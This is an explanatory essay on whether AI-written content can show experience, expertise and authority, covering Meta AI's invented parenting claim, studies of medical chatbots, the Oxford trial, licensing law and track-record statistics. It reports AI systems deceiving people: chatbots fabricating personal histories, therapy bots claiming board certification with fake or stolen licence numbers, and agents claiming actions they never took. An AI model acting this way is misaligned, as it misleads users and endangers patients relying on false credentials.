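In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group with tens of thousands of members asked whether anyone had experience of New York City's gifted programmes with a "2e" child. A "2e", or "twice exceptional", child is both academically gifted and disabled. According to 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child*, the top-ranked comment came from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The comment began "I have a child who is also 2e," then described a positive experience at a named school, praised the teachers and mentioned mixed reviews of another programme. 404 Media verified that the post was real.

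When members confronted it, the chatbot apologised and wrote, "I'm just a large language model, I don't have experiences or children". The comments later disappeared, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The same report described a forum near Boston for swapping unwanted items, where the chatbot offered two items that didn't exist, a "gently used" camera and a portable air conditioner that it "never ended up using". Meta said the technology was new and might not always return the response the company intended.

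The offer in Boston came exactly one hour after the user's post. According to Facebook's help page, the chatbot would join a conversation if someone invited it, or if someone asked a question in a post and nobody responded within an hour. Meta had therefore set it up to answer when nobody with the relevant experience had yet replied, which is when a false claim of experience is most likely to be the only answer.

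The chatbot may well have been right that the school had knowledgeable teachers, and it may have learned this from real parents' posts. An answer that linked to those posts and reported them as other people's would have been a legitimate summary. But the parent had asked for members' own experiences, and the chatbot made one up.

The comment carried the name "Meta AI", which helps explain why members could challenge it. Copying the text elsewhere would have removed the only clear sign that it was false. The top ranking does not prove that parents liked the comment, because Facebook may have ranked it highly for other reasons.

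Newer models can still invent first-hand experience. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that a model made up personal history, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup, on about 40% of its turns when the conversation invited it to share something in return. The figure comes from one preprint and applies to conversations that encourage the behaviour, not to ordinary questions. A single instruction removed the effect. If that holds for other models, companies can mostly stop their chatbots from inventing a past, but someone who wants fake reviews can leave the instruction out.

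Invented experiences are not always convincing. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), a study of the audio discussions that Google's NotebookLM generates from documents, found only one case of an artificial host claiming a personal experience. The host introduced the story with "I swear this happened", but it was generic and made little sense in context.

### Why readers associate personal detail with a human writer

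Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 participants on whether people can recognise generated descriptions of a person. They collected real profiles from Airbnb hosts, OkCupid users and freelancers on Guru.com, and trained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on them to produce new ones. In the three main experiments, each participant read a mixture of real and generated profiles and judged which were which. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor feedback after every answer helped.

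Participants nevertheless agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, which suggested that they shared some mistaken rules. Many said they had taken details about family and life experiences as signs of a human author. They were more likely to judge a profile human if it used the first person or mentioned family, but neither feature was significantly more common in the human-written profiles. Repetition and nonsense were useful clues, and a rule based on those two alone would have been right 58.8% of the time.

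In the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues used participants' earlier judgements to predict which generated profiles people would take for human, then showed new participants a sample from the top fifth. People judged these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. This is the closest experimental parallel to the pushchair example. The researchers had only selected the texts that best matched readers' expectations, without making the models any better at describing a life.

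Readers probably learned these expectations from a time when people who wrote "my daughter" normally had one. The assumption was reliable because few people had a reason to lie about such things in passing, but a model can generate the same false detail without difficulty or consequence.

The study is limited evidence about today's chatbots because its models were old and trained on real profiles, so they copied the profiles' use of the first person. A chatbot with ordinary settings may write differently. In the debates that *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* analysed, people used more first-person singular pronouns than GPT-4 did, so first-person language can be a valid clue for some output. *A moral Turing test* found that readers used first-person language to guess the source of moral judgements and identified the AI's more often than chance, even after the researchers had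 made some of the AI text more human. However, that text came from GPT-3.5, which is also an old model.

*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports a small test in which readers tried to tell a machine's literary translation from a person's and explained their choice. They mentioned a related clue, voice and emotional tone, in 2 of 17 correct guesses and 5 of 13 wrong ones, where they had found the human translation "flat" and "mechanical". With so few readers this is only suggestive, but it agrees with the earlier experiments.

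Software now does much better than people did in those experiments. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to tell 1,000 human texts from 15,000 generated ones. The models from 2026 were right 93.7% of the time on average. They missed 13.4% of the texts by 2026 models, including their own, and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human ones. If one review in ten came from a recent model, a detector with those error rates would flag about 119 of every 1,000 reviews, including 32 written by people.

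Specific detail can mislead software too. Yuan and colleagues found that explanations from four of the models, including one from 2026, mentioned detailed examples or apparent expertise more often when the model mistook generated text for human writing than when it identified the text correctly. Some researchers instruct models to use the same rule as readers. *READER* (2026), for example, prompts a model to treat "specific experiential references" as a sign of a human writer.

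Even a perfect detector would only identify whether a person or a model wrote a text, while Google's experience criterion concerns whether the writer has first-hand experience of the subject. A detector would pass a review that a hotel owner wrote about her own hotel under a guest's name, although she never stayed there as a guest. It might flag a parent's complaint about a pushchair they had really used if they asked a model to tidy up the wording.

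### Whether a log can replace experience

An agent, which is a model connected to tools, can run a program or go through a website's checkout. When it writes "I ran the tests and two failed", this may be literally true. The software that runs its commands can log each one, along with the time, the version of the program and the result.

The annotation scheme in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reflects this difference. It counts a chatbot's claim to have performed a physical task as a misrepresentation of its abilities, but excludes actions it can perform, such as searching the internet. However, a chatbot that can search may not have done so when it says it did. Models also claim abilities they lack in serious situations, which *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) studies using fictional cases of violence between people. Without other support,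 an agent's claim to have done something is therefore weak evidence that it did.

A log is better evidence if the tools produced it and the model couldn't edit it, because a model can write a fake log in its answer as easily as a fake anecdote. The log also has to be relevant to the specific claim. If an agent completed a purchase in 14 seconds, its log supports the claim that the checkout worked that day, but not the claim that an elderly customer would find it easy.

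When these conditions hold, a log can take the place of first-hand experience as evidence, and it is often better evidence. A human reviewer usually offers only her word and her memory, whereas someone who doubts an agent's log can run the same commands on the same version of the program and compare the results. But a log is harder to judge than Google's hair-styling video, because a reader who can't program may not be able to tell whether the log is relevant and would need someone else to check it.

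Logs are much less useful for showing what a product is like to live with. A machine that folded a pushchair 5,000 times would give better evidence about the hinge than any parent could. But it would show how the pushchair folds in the rain with a crying baby only if someone had thought to test for that, whereas parents discover such problems without planning to. A log also wouldn't make an agent a fellow patient on the cancer forum.

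The person judging the answer also has to see the log. A rater who sees only the sentence "I ran the code and it works" is in the same position as the rater of the pushchair answers, even if a log exists. Developers who want agents to get credit for real testing would have to show raters the log beside the answer and give them enough time to check at least part of it.

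## Expertise: credentials, competence and the look of competence

Search raters usually can't observe a writer's knowledge or skill, so they look at degrees, job titles, or whether the prose reads as if an expert wrote it. A language model can write such prose and pass many of the exams that people must pass to earn the title, but people can't tell from either ability whether they should follow its advice.

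### How the three come apart

Competence is the ability to get things right in the situations where people will rely on it. A credential is a third party's statement, usually from a university or a licensing board, that someone has met a standard. The look of competence is the surface cues that make a person or a text seem competent to someone who can't check.

A surgeon who moves abroad may be highly competent but have no credential that her new country recognises. A doctor who stopped reading journals in 1995 may have a valid licence and outdated knowledge. An impostor in a white coat looks competent but has neither the skill nor the credentials, and a brilliant diagnostician who mumbles may have both without looking competent.

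Patients can rarely judge competence directly, so they depend on credentials and the look of competence. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study of AI answers to patients' questions, ten laypeople gave every model similarly favourable ratings. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when five physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. Credentials are useful to patients because an impostor can't get one just by sounding right.

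### Why a human credential is informative

A written examination tests a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, but passing it is also evidence of abilities it doesn't test. Suppose half of all candidates can take a good medical history, and 90% of them pass the examination, compared with 30% of the rest. A candidate who passes then has a 75% chance of being good at taking histories, up from 50%, even if no question was about that skill. These figures are invented, but the inference works whenever people tend to acquire the tested and untested abilities together. Medical students do because they learn both from the same teachers and on the same wards. Doctors normally must also practise under supervision before working alone.

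The other reason is that a professional body can withdraw a licence. A doctor who could lose her career has a strong motive to be careful and to refer patients she can't help. Withdrawing licences also removes some of the worst doctors, so the remaining licences become slightly better evidence of competence.

Models learn mostly from text, so a model that passes an examination may lack an ability that accompanies good results in people. Models now get near-perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). If nearly all models pass, including those that are bad at taking patients' histories, a pass is almost no evidence of that skill. A model's training data may also have included some of the questions.

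One advantage of testing a model is that every copy of a given version has the same abilities, so the results of one large test can apply to millions of conversations, while a doctor's exam result applies only to that doctor. But the model's results apply only to the version and settings tested, and a company can change either overnight.

The second reason doesn't hold at all. The Medical Board of California (2026) explains that only a natural person with a licence in good standing can practise medicine in the state, so a model has no licence to lose. A developer can withdraw a bad model, and a court may be able to order it to, but that penalty falls on a company that hasn't read the answer the particular patient received.

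### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether a model's success on medical cases carries over to the people who use it. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The team worked with doctors to prepare ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*. In one scenario, a young man developed a severe headache after a night out with friends.

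The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to use one of these models or their usual resources, such as an internet search, the National Health Service website or their own experience. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital.

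Gulf Today's *Artificial intelligence chatbots give bad health advice reveals new research* (2026) reported that participants who used a model identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The models had been right about the condition almost every time, but this didn't help the participants, who could ask them anything they liked.

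The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants often didn't know what information a model needed, and that small changes in the wording of a question could produce very different answers. It also reports that the models mixed good advice with bad, and that participants struggled to tell them apart. The look of competence probably added to that difficulty, since nothing in the wording showed which recommendation to ignore.

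*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* offers an explanation for the gap. Someone who writes an examination case has already decided which facts matter and included them. A person with a headache may not know that a stiff neck is important, so they don't mention it. A model that would have recognised the condition from the full case then gives advice based on a partial one. The paper argues that models have the knowledge to ask for missing facts, but that their training gives them no objective to do so. They learn first to continue text, then to produce answers people like.

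The users don't deserve all the blame for leaving things out, because doctors' patients do too, and part of a doctor's competence is knowing what to ask. The trial can't show how much better a doctor would have done, because no group consulted one. Participants also worked from written scenarios. People who are actually ill could notice new symptoms and answer questions about them, though they might also be frightened or confused.

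The trial is good evidence that a high score on complete cases doesn't qualify a model to advise the public. Its main result was that the models were no more helpful than other resources, not that they were worse. It doesn't show that the models lacked medical knowledge, or establish how they would perform with expert users. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians whose work involved skin conditions made 736 paired decisions with a model's help. The invitation didn't disclose that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Their training helped them benefit from the model but didn't fully protect them from its mistakes.

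### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current models are much more capable. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so it is unknown whether they would help the public more. Most of the newer evidence comes from tests without members of the public.

In *LiveMedBench*, a medical benchmark from February 2026, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 performed best, but even the top models frequently failed to ask for missing information before giving advice. This is one possible explanation for the Oxford result, and the weakness persisted in models more than a year newer. GPT-5.2 is no longer the latest model, though, and developers can presumably train models to ask questions.

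The same benchmark gives two reasons to distrust broad labels. Models did better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry, paediatric surgery or allergy, so a good average could falsely reassure someone whose question falls in a weak area. Specialised medical models also did worst as a group, behind both commercial and general open-source models, so the word "medical" in a model's name was not a sign of greater competence on these tests.

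An average score can also hide how well a model handles the cases that matter most. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a comparison in which a model outscored physicians overall but was not significantly better at including "cannot-miss" diagnoses, which are dangerous to overlook. The model was not shown to be worse at this, but those diagnoses matter more than the overall score to a patient deciding whether to go to hospital.

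To claim that a current model can advise the public, a developer would need to run a trial like the Oxford one. Another near-perfect examination score would not support the claim, because the 2024 models did almost as well when given the complete scenarios and still failed to help.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Users and companies often start a prompt with an expert persona, a line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The line adds no medical knowledge, but it might help if it made the model use knowledge that it otherwise wouldn't. Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has often encouraged the practice.

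Early results on persona prompting were mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reviews work suggesting that roles can improve reasoning and adaptation to a subject. It also reviews a study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that personas did not reliably improve answers to factual questions when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

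*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks. Expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, a somewhat more favourable result than Zheng and colleagues found. But persona details that were irrelevant to the task lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Mentioning an irrelevant fact about a human cardiologist doesn't reduce her knowledge of cardiology, so the drop suggests that a persona is better understood as text that affects the output, sometimes unpredictably, than as a reliable way to draw expertise from a model.

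Researchers at Wharton's Generative AI Labs then tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. I give this result more weight than the older studies, although testing only questions with a right answer may not reveal other benefits. A persona could, for instance, help a model choose the level of detail a specialist wants.

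The more recent *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity when it answered medical cases with no role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in the wrong one. The median difference from no role was 0.048 for the right specialist and 0.082 for the wrong one. An orthopaedic resident and a medical student also compared the answers, making a total of 246 judgements on 41 cases. The researchers' internal measure predicted which answer the raters would prefer in 64.3% of the comparisons between no role and the wrong specialist, but it did no better than chance between no role and the right specialist.

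So giving the model the right role seems to have made little measurable difference, while giving it the wrong one made more. This is tentative, because it rests on two raters and one fairly small model. It does fit the accuracy results, since the right role adds little to a question about a broken wrist, which is already clearly about orthopaedics.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* notes, however, that prompts can substantially change the style of a response, and people who write personas often want a professional voice. If the voice changes and the accuracy doesn't, the persona has only made the response look more competent. That look takes almost no effort to produce, but it would take experiments on judges to find out whether they reward it.

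### False claims to a licence

A persona becomes more dangerous when the model also claims that a licensing board has approved it. In May 2025, The San Francisco Standard's *Fake credentials, stolen licenses* reported that therapy chatbots from at least two companies insisted they were board-certified, and that some gave out the licence numbers of real therapists. Looking up a licence number exposes a made-up one, but a stolen one can pass that check unless the user also compares the name on the register or contacts the therapist.

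Users had exchanged 46 million messages with a Character.AI chatbot called "Therapist: I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy), according to Thubron, in *Character.AI and Meta "therapy" chatbots spark FTC complaint*. Character.AI lets people chat with customised characters, many of them fictional. A complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission, led by the Consumer Federation of America, cited the chatbot and pointed out that both Character.AI and Meta claimed to prohibit characters that give medical advice.

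California's existing laws protecting medical titles explicitly applied only when individuals or corporations misrepresented themselves as medical providers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) closed this gap. The governor approved it in October 2025, and licensing boards could enforce it from January 1, 2026.

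The law extends existing bans on misusing professional terms, letters and phrases to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them in its advertising or functionality. A company whose chatbot introduces itself as "Dr. Smith, MD" would presumably break this rule. The law also bans wording that states or implies that a licensed human is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments. An app that claimed "our nurses have reviewed your symptoms" would presumably violate this ban if only a model had processed them. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, so a popular chatbot could accumulate many. The relevant licensing board can seek an injunction or restraining order.

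It is less clear how much of the look of competence the law covers. Epstein Becker Green's *The AI Doctor Is Out*, a law firm's commentary, interprets the law as covering professional terminology and even conversational tone, but the law's text mentions only terms, letters and phrases. The law's word "implies" leaves some room for argument, but I doubt a court would treat calm, fluent medical prose as a claim to hold a licence. A company could probably comply by removing the titles and leaving every other surface cue in place.

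It is sensible for the law to ban false titles but not a knowledgeable tone. A false title is easy to identify and has no legitimate use in medical advice, whereas a ban on sounding knowledgeable would also catch clear and accurate answers. But although the law protects the meaning of the credential, it gives patients no information about the competence of a chatbot that doesn't claim one.

### Enforcement in 2026

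The Medical Board of California planned an enforcement code for the new law in its *Legislative Analysis* (2025), but the most prominent state action of 2026 came from Pennsylvania. Since February, a task force there had been looking for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. On May 1, the state sued Character.AI's parent company in the Commonwealth Court and asked for an order to stop its chatbots from practising medicine unlawfully.

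According to the lawsuit, a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and found a character with the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator described feeling sad and empty, and the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). It also claimed to have a degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a fake licence number.

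The company declined to comment on the lawsuit but said its site tells users that characters are not real people and that what they say "should be treated as fiction", according to PhillyVoice's *An AI chatbot posed as a licensed mental health provider* (2026). This defence has some merit for an entertainment site, since a novelist can invent a psychiatrist without practising medicine. But a novel's reader doesn't describe her own symptoms to the character and receive an assessment. Although the doctor was fictional, the chatbot's reply was potentially real advice for the patient.

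A reporter for Spotlight PA tested other popular companion and role-playing chatbots by choosing a doctor character or writing a description that would create one. In June, White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The companies had not blocked the claim a month after Pennsylvania sued a competitor over it. The reporter had set up the role, though, so the chatbots might not claim a licence unprompted.

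Some states have gone beyond regulating titles and restricted the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. California has considered a similar restriction for medicine. AB 1979, a bill the Medical Board of California (2026) described in August, would stop certain health care organisations from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. Under such rules, a chatbot can be unlawful even if it admits it has no licence, because the rules restrict who may provide care. A private lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*.

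### Overstated and false credentials in the rater guidelines

Google tells raters to give a page a Low rating if its creator's claims of expertise seem overstated or seem to be there just to impress visitors, and the Lowest rating if the credentials are false. Blatantly misrepresenting medical credentials can make a page harmfully misleading even if the main content alone would not.

By these standards, a page of advice from a chatbot that merely called itself an expert would fare a little better than one from a chatbot with an invented licence. Neither claim would count in the page's favour, because Google doesn't accept a bare "I'm an expert!" as evidence.

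When a company truthfully advertises its model's score on a medical licensing exam, the rating is harder to decide. The score can be verified, and the company hasn't invented a doctor. But if it uses the score to persuade patients to follow the chatbot's advice, they may assume that the score means what it would mean for a person. Given the Oxford trial, I think a careful rater could reasonably call that mildly misleading and choose Low, unless the company also published evidence that the model helps the people who use it.

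## Authoritativeness: what can carry a track record

A pharmacist who knows every common drug interaction but has never published has expertise without authoritativeness. She isn't a go-to source, because only her customers know to ask her. Popularity isn't enough either, since a comedian with ten million followers isn't known as a source on drug interactions.

Some sources are authoritative because somebody appointed them. Google gives raters the example of AnnualCreditReport.com, the only source federally authorised to provide free credit reports in the United States. It would keep that status even if it made a few mistakes. An airline's chatbot is likewise an official source on the airline's fares, even when it gets them wrong. Other sources earn authority through a track record, the checked history of how often a source has been right on a given kind of question. Google's examples include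 *The Christian Science Monitor*, a newspaper that has won several prestigious awards. A general-purpose chatbot is not the official source on most topics people ask about, so it would have to earn its authority through a track record.

Just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, according to BBC research. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, describes that research and concludes from its own findings that AI assistants are "still not a reliable way to access and consume news". The public's trust would be good evidence of authoritativeness only if it came from people who had checked the answers.

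### Four possible carriers

A single answer has no history, so a track record has to belong to something that also produced earlier answers. This could be the model version, the product, or the developer. The record could also cover only the model's results on one kind of question.

A model version is a fixed set of numbers, called weights, that training produced. While the weights stay the same, last month's test results are evidence about today's answers. But the weights only determine how probable each next word is, and the software usually picks among the likely words at random, so the same version can answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Its track record is therefore a rate of correct answers. That rate applies to users only if the testers generated answers the way the product does. For example, a test that keeps the best of five answers doesn't measure how often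 a product that generates only one will be correct.

A model's answers can also change while its weights stay the same. A company that builds a service on a model writes its own system prompt, and irrelevant details there can make the answers worse, as they did in the tests of expert personas. If the model can search the web, its answers also depend on which pages it finds, so a newly published article can change them. Search can also improve a track record. In an earlier study, medical information scientists at Vanderbilt could not confirm the existence of many references given by their hospital's internal chatbot. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2026) tested five newer public chatbots in *Comparing five generative AI chatbots’ answers to LLM-generated clinical questions*. Four of them commonly gave direct links, but the team had not yet checked whether the linked pages supported the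 answers.

Most users know only the product's name. Blasingame and colleagues could identify the model behind four of their five chatbots, but Microsoft's Copilot didn't specify one and chose a model automatically based on what the user typed. Copilot could still have a record as a product, much as a newspaper keeps its readers' trust when reporters leave, because its editors and procedures remain. A product's record deserves similar trust only if the company tests each new model well enough to keep the quality steady.

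Bad records go out of date as well. The BBC tested four assistants on news questions twice, and the share of answers with at least one significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second, a few months later. The researchers used the free versions in the second round, so the two rounds may not have tested quite the same products. Even so, by the summer of 2025, someone relying on the first figure might have judged the assistants too harshly.

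The developer lasts longest, but its record is the least specific. Google tells raters to research the underlying company when it publishes in several places. This makes sense for a newspaper with a website and a video channel, because the same organisation checks both, but it works less well for AI products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread. Chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Google offers both a chatbot and search summaries, so readers can't tell from its name alone how well a product will perform. A developer's record is better evidence of its conduct, such as whether it publishes unfavourable test results and corrects errors that users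 report.

A model's results are most relevant to a particular answer when they cover the same kind of question and come from the same version with the same prompt and tools. A measured error rate is probably more useful than an admiring article, which may be about a version that the company has since replaced. Yet Google asks raters researching a website's reputation to find information written by people, "not statistics or other machine-compiled information". This instruction is sensible for traffic figures, but it also excludes error rates.

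### Choosing the comparison class

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on medical questions overall, but only 60% of the time on drug interactions. A user asks whether it is safe to take two particular drugs together, and the model says yes. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong if the judge treats it as a medical answer, but a 40% chance if the judge treats it as an answer about drug interactions. Both figures are correct, even though the text of the answer is the same.

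The overall score can hide the weakness almost completely. If 5% of the test questions were about drug interactions, the model's accuracy on the rest would be (0.90 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.95, or about 91.6%. Raising its score on drug interactions from 60% to 100% would lift the overall score by only two percentage points, so a developer could leave the problem unfixed and still advertise 90% accuracy.

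The choice of class can also change which source the user should believe. Suppose a reference website is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions about drug interactions, and it says that the combination is unsafe. Exactly one of the two must be right. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is the model is

(model right × website wrong) / (model right × website wrong + model wrong × website right).

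Based on the model's overall accuracy, the probability that it is right is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 69%, so the user should believe the model. Based on its accuracy on drug interactions, the probability is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 27%, so the user should believe the website. The second calculation is the right one because the user knows that the question is about drug interactions and that the model is less accurate on them.

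Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. The judge could narrow the class from drug interactions to interactions with blood thinners, and then to those in people over 80. Each narrower class fits the question better but contains fewer checked answers. If the model got 600 of 1,000 drug-interaction questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 57% and 63%. If it got 8 of 10 right on blood thinners in people over 80, a standard 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much help. A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest class that has enough data, and to choose it before seeing which class makes the model look best.

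These differences also occur in practice. The EBU put the same 30 news questions to four assistants in 14 languages and counted how often the answers had significant problems other than sourcing. Such problems appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, so overall accuracy on news would be a poor guide to either question. The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines, detailed figures and questions that required separating fact from opinion.

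A model's track record can depend as much on who is asking as on the topic. In the Oxford trial, the models did very well on complete scenarios but gave members of the public no advantage over their usual resources. A record on complete, well-written questions is therefore a different kind of record from one with the public.

### How many correct answers make a record

Suppose a hospital will use a model for drug-interaction questions only if there is good evidence that the model is more than 95% accurate. The hospital picks questions at random from the ones its staff ask, generates a fresh answer to each, and has an expert check the answers. It then works out how surprising the results would be if the model's accuracy were 95% or lower.

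A model that is exactly 95% accurate would get n answers in a row right with probability 0.95ⁿ, and a less accurate model would do so less often. By the usual 5% standard, the hospital can reject an accuracy of 95% or lower once this probability falls below 0.05. The probability is about 0.051 for 58 answers and about 0.048 for 59, so the hospital needs 59 consecutive correct answers. If it had planned in advance to allow one mistake, it would need 93 answers. To show that accuracy is above 99%, it would need 299 consecutive correct answers.

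Even a model that is right 99% of the time would fail this test nearly half the time, because its chance of getting 59 answers right in a row is only about 55%. Passing doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the model is good enough, because that chance depends partly on how likely the model was to be good enough before the test. The answers also have to be independent. If the hospital asked the same question 59 times, it would learn how consistently the model answers that question, but very little about how it answers others.

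Human experts' time is often the main cost of testing. At Vanderbilt, an information scientist has taken about eight hours on average to produce a full evidence summary on one clinical question. At that rate, 59 questions would take 472 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks for one person. Most drug-interaction questions are probably quicker to check, but a hospital that wanted to test several kinds of question would soon need a similar number of hours.

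If the company updates the model after 40 correct answers, the count goes back to zero. Those answers came from a version the hospital no longer uses, and the calculation can't combine them with answers from the new one. This is stricter than common sense, since an update normally leaves most abilities roughly as they were, so the old results give some reason for optimism. But the update may have damaged the ability the hospital cares about, and the hospital can't find out without testing.

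Building a track record for a new version can take less work than building the first one. Once experts have established the right answers, the hospital can put the same questions to the new version in minutes and then compare its answers with the key. The questions may leak into a model's training data, or medical knowledge may change, so the hospital would have to keep the questions private and replace some of them regularly. Similarly, for news, DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster's page about the EBU study, reports that the participating broadcasters consider ongoing independent monitoring essential because AI develops so fast, and that they are looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

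Small tests are even less useful for choosing between products. Blasingame and colleagues compared five chatbots' answers to 45 clinical questions with an information scientist's summaries. Gemini's answers fully matched the summary on 13 questions and Grok-3's on only 7, but the differences among the five chatbots were not statistically significant. A buyer who chose Gemini for its six-question lead could easily be relying on luck. Matching a summary also doesn't prove that an answer is right, and the team did not treat its summaries as the correct answers.

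### Reputation as discipline

A good reputation is evidence of past accuracy, and it also gives its holder a reason to be careful now. A medical columnist who could lose 20 years of readers' trust over one careless article checks doses before she publishes and avoids subjects she doesn't know. Readers benefit from her caution even if they have never looked up her record.

This kind of discipline works only if somebody is likely to notice the error and trace it to the author, and even then it can fail. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations*, reported that a publication from one of the world's best-known accounting firms contained a large amount of invented material. The risk to its considerable reputation evidently did not make the firm check the text well enough, although readers at least knew which firm had published it.

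A model's developer has customers, investors and possible lawsuits to consider, even though the model itself has no career to protect. Courts in Munich and Aachen have held Google responsible for false statements in its AI-written answers. For some purposes, this pressure may work better than an author's fear of embarrassment. A developer that fixes a recurring error can improve the answers every user gets, while a columnist who learns from a mistake improves only her own articles.

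The pressure is much weaker for any single answer. A columnist might publish 50 articles a year, and one serious error would damage her reputation. A chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day and gets 5% of them wrong gives five million wrong answers, and its developer will hear about very few. The developer therefore has good reason to prevent errors that are common, make headlines or lead to lawsuits, but much less reason to worry about a rare mistake concerning an obscure drug, which the user may never discover.

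Having money at stake can also motivate a company to protect its reputation without improving its product. OpenEvidence, which sells a medical AI service that draws only on clinical sources, has been valued by investors at $17 billion. After a study in *Nature Medicine* found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed specialised products including OpenEvidence's, the company accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" failings in their methods, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The criticisms may be right, but a company with that much at stake has reason to attack an unfavourable study even if the study is sound. Its objections therefore need independent checking as much as the study does.

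The assistants also show little of the columnist's restraint. In the EBU study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. Most were ordinary news questions that deserved an answer, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily bad. But refusals became rarer while a large share of the answers still had serious problems, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers are cautious because they fear for their reputation.

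Part of the penalty for an AI system's errors also falls on the sources it summarises. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, and audiences blamed both the AI company and the news organisation. A broadcaster can therefore lose trust over a sentence it never published. The risk of lost business and lawsuits gives developers some of the incentive to be careful that reputation gives an author, but it applies to the system as a whole and can't assure a reader that anyone took care over a particular answer.

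### Authority borrowed from sources

A model without a record can cite sources that have one. If an answer about drug interactions links to a national formulary that contains the claim, the reader can rely on the formulary's record and largely ignore the model's. This would avoid the comparison-class problem and the need to restart the count after every update. Citations can also give an answer undeserved credit, because judges often prefer answers with more citations, and even fake references can sway an automated judge.

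*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper about health misinformation, separates three questions a reader needs answered about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It argues that an ordinary list of citations often answers only the first question, and sometimes not reliably.

The way a system produces its citations affects what they are worth. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on models that support their text with evidence. Of the methods that used outside sources, 58% retrieved documents first and then wrote an answer from them, while 18% wrote the answer first and then looked for documents to match. With the second method, the system finds the cited page after making the claim, though a reader would naturally assume the claim came from that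 page. The page may still support the claim, but few readers open it to check.

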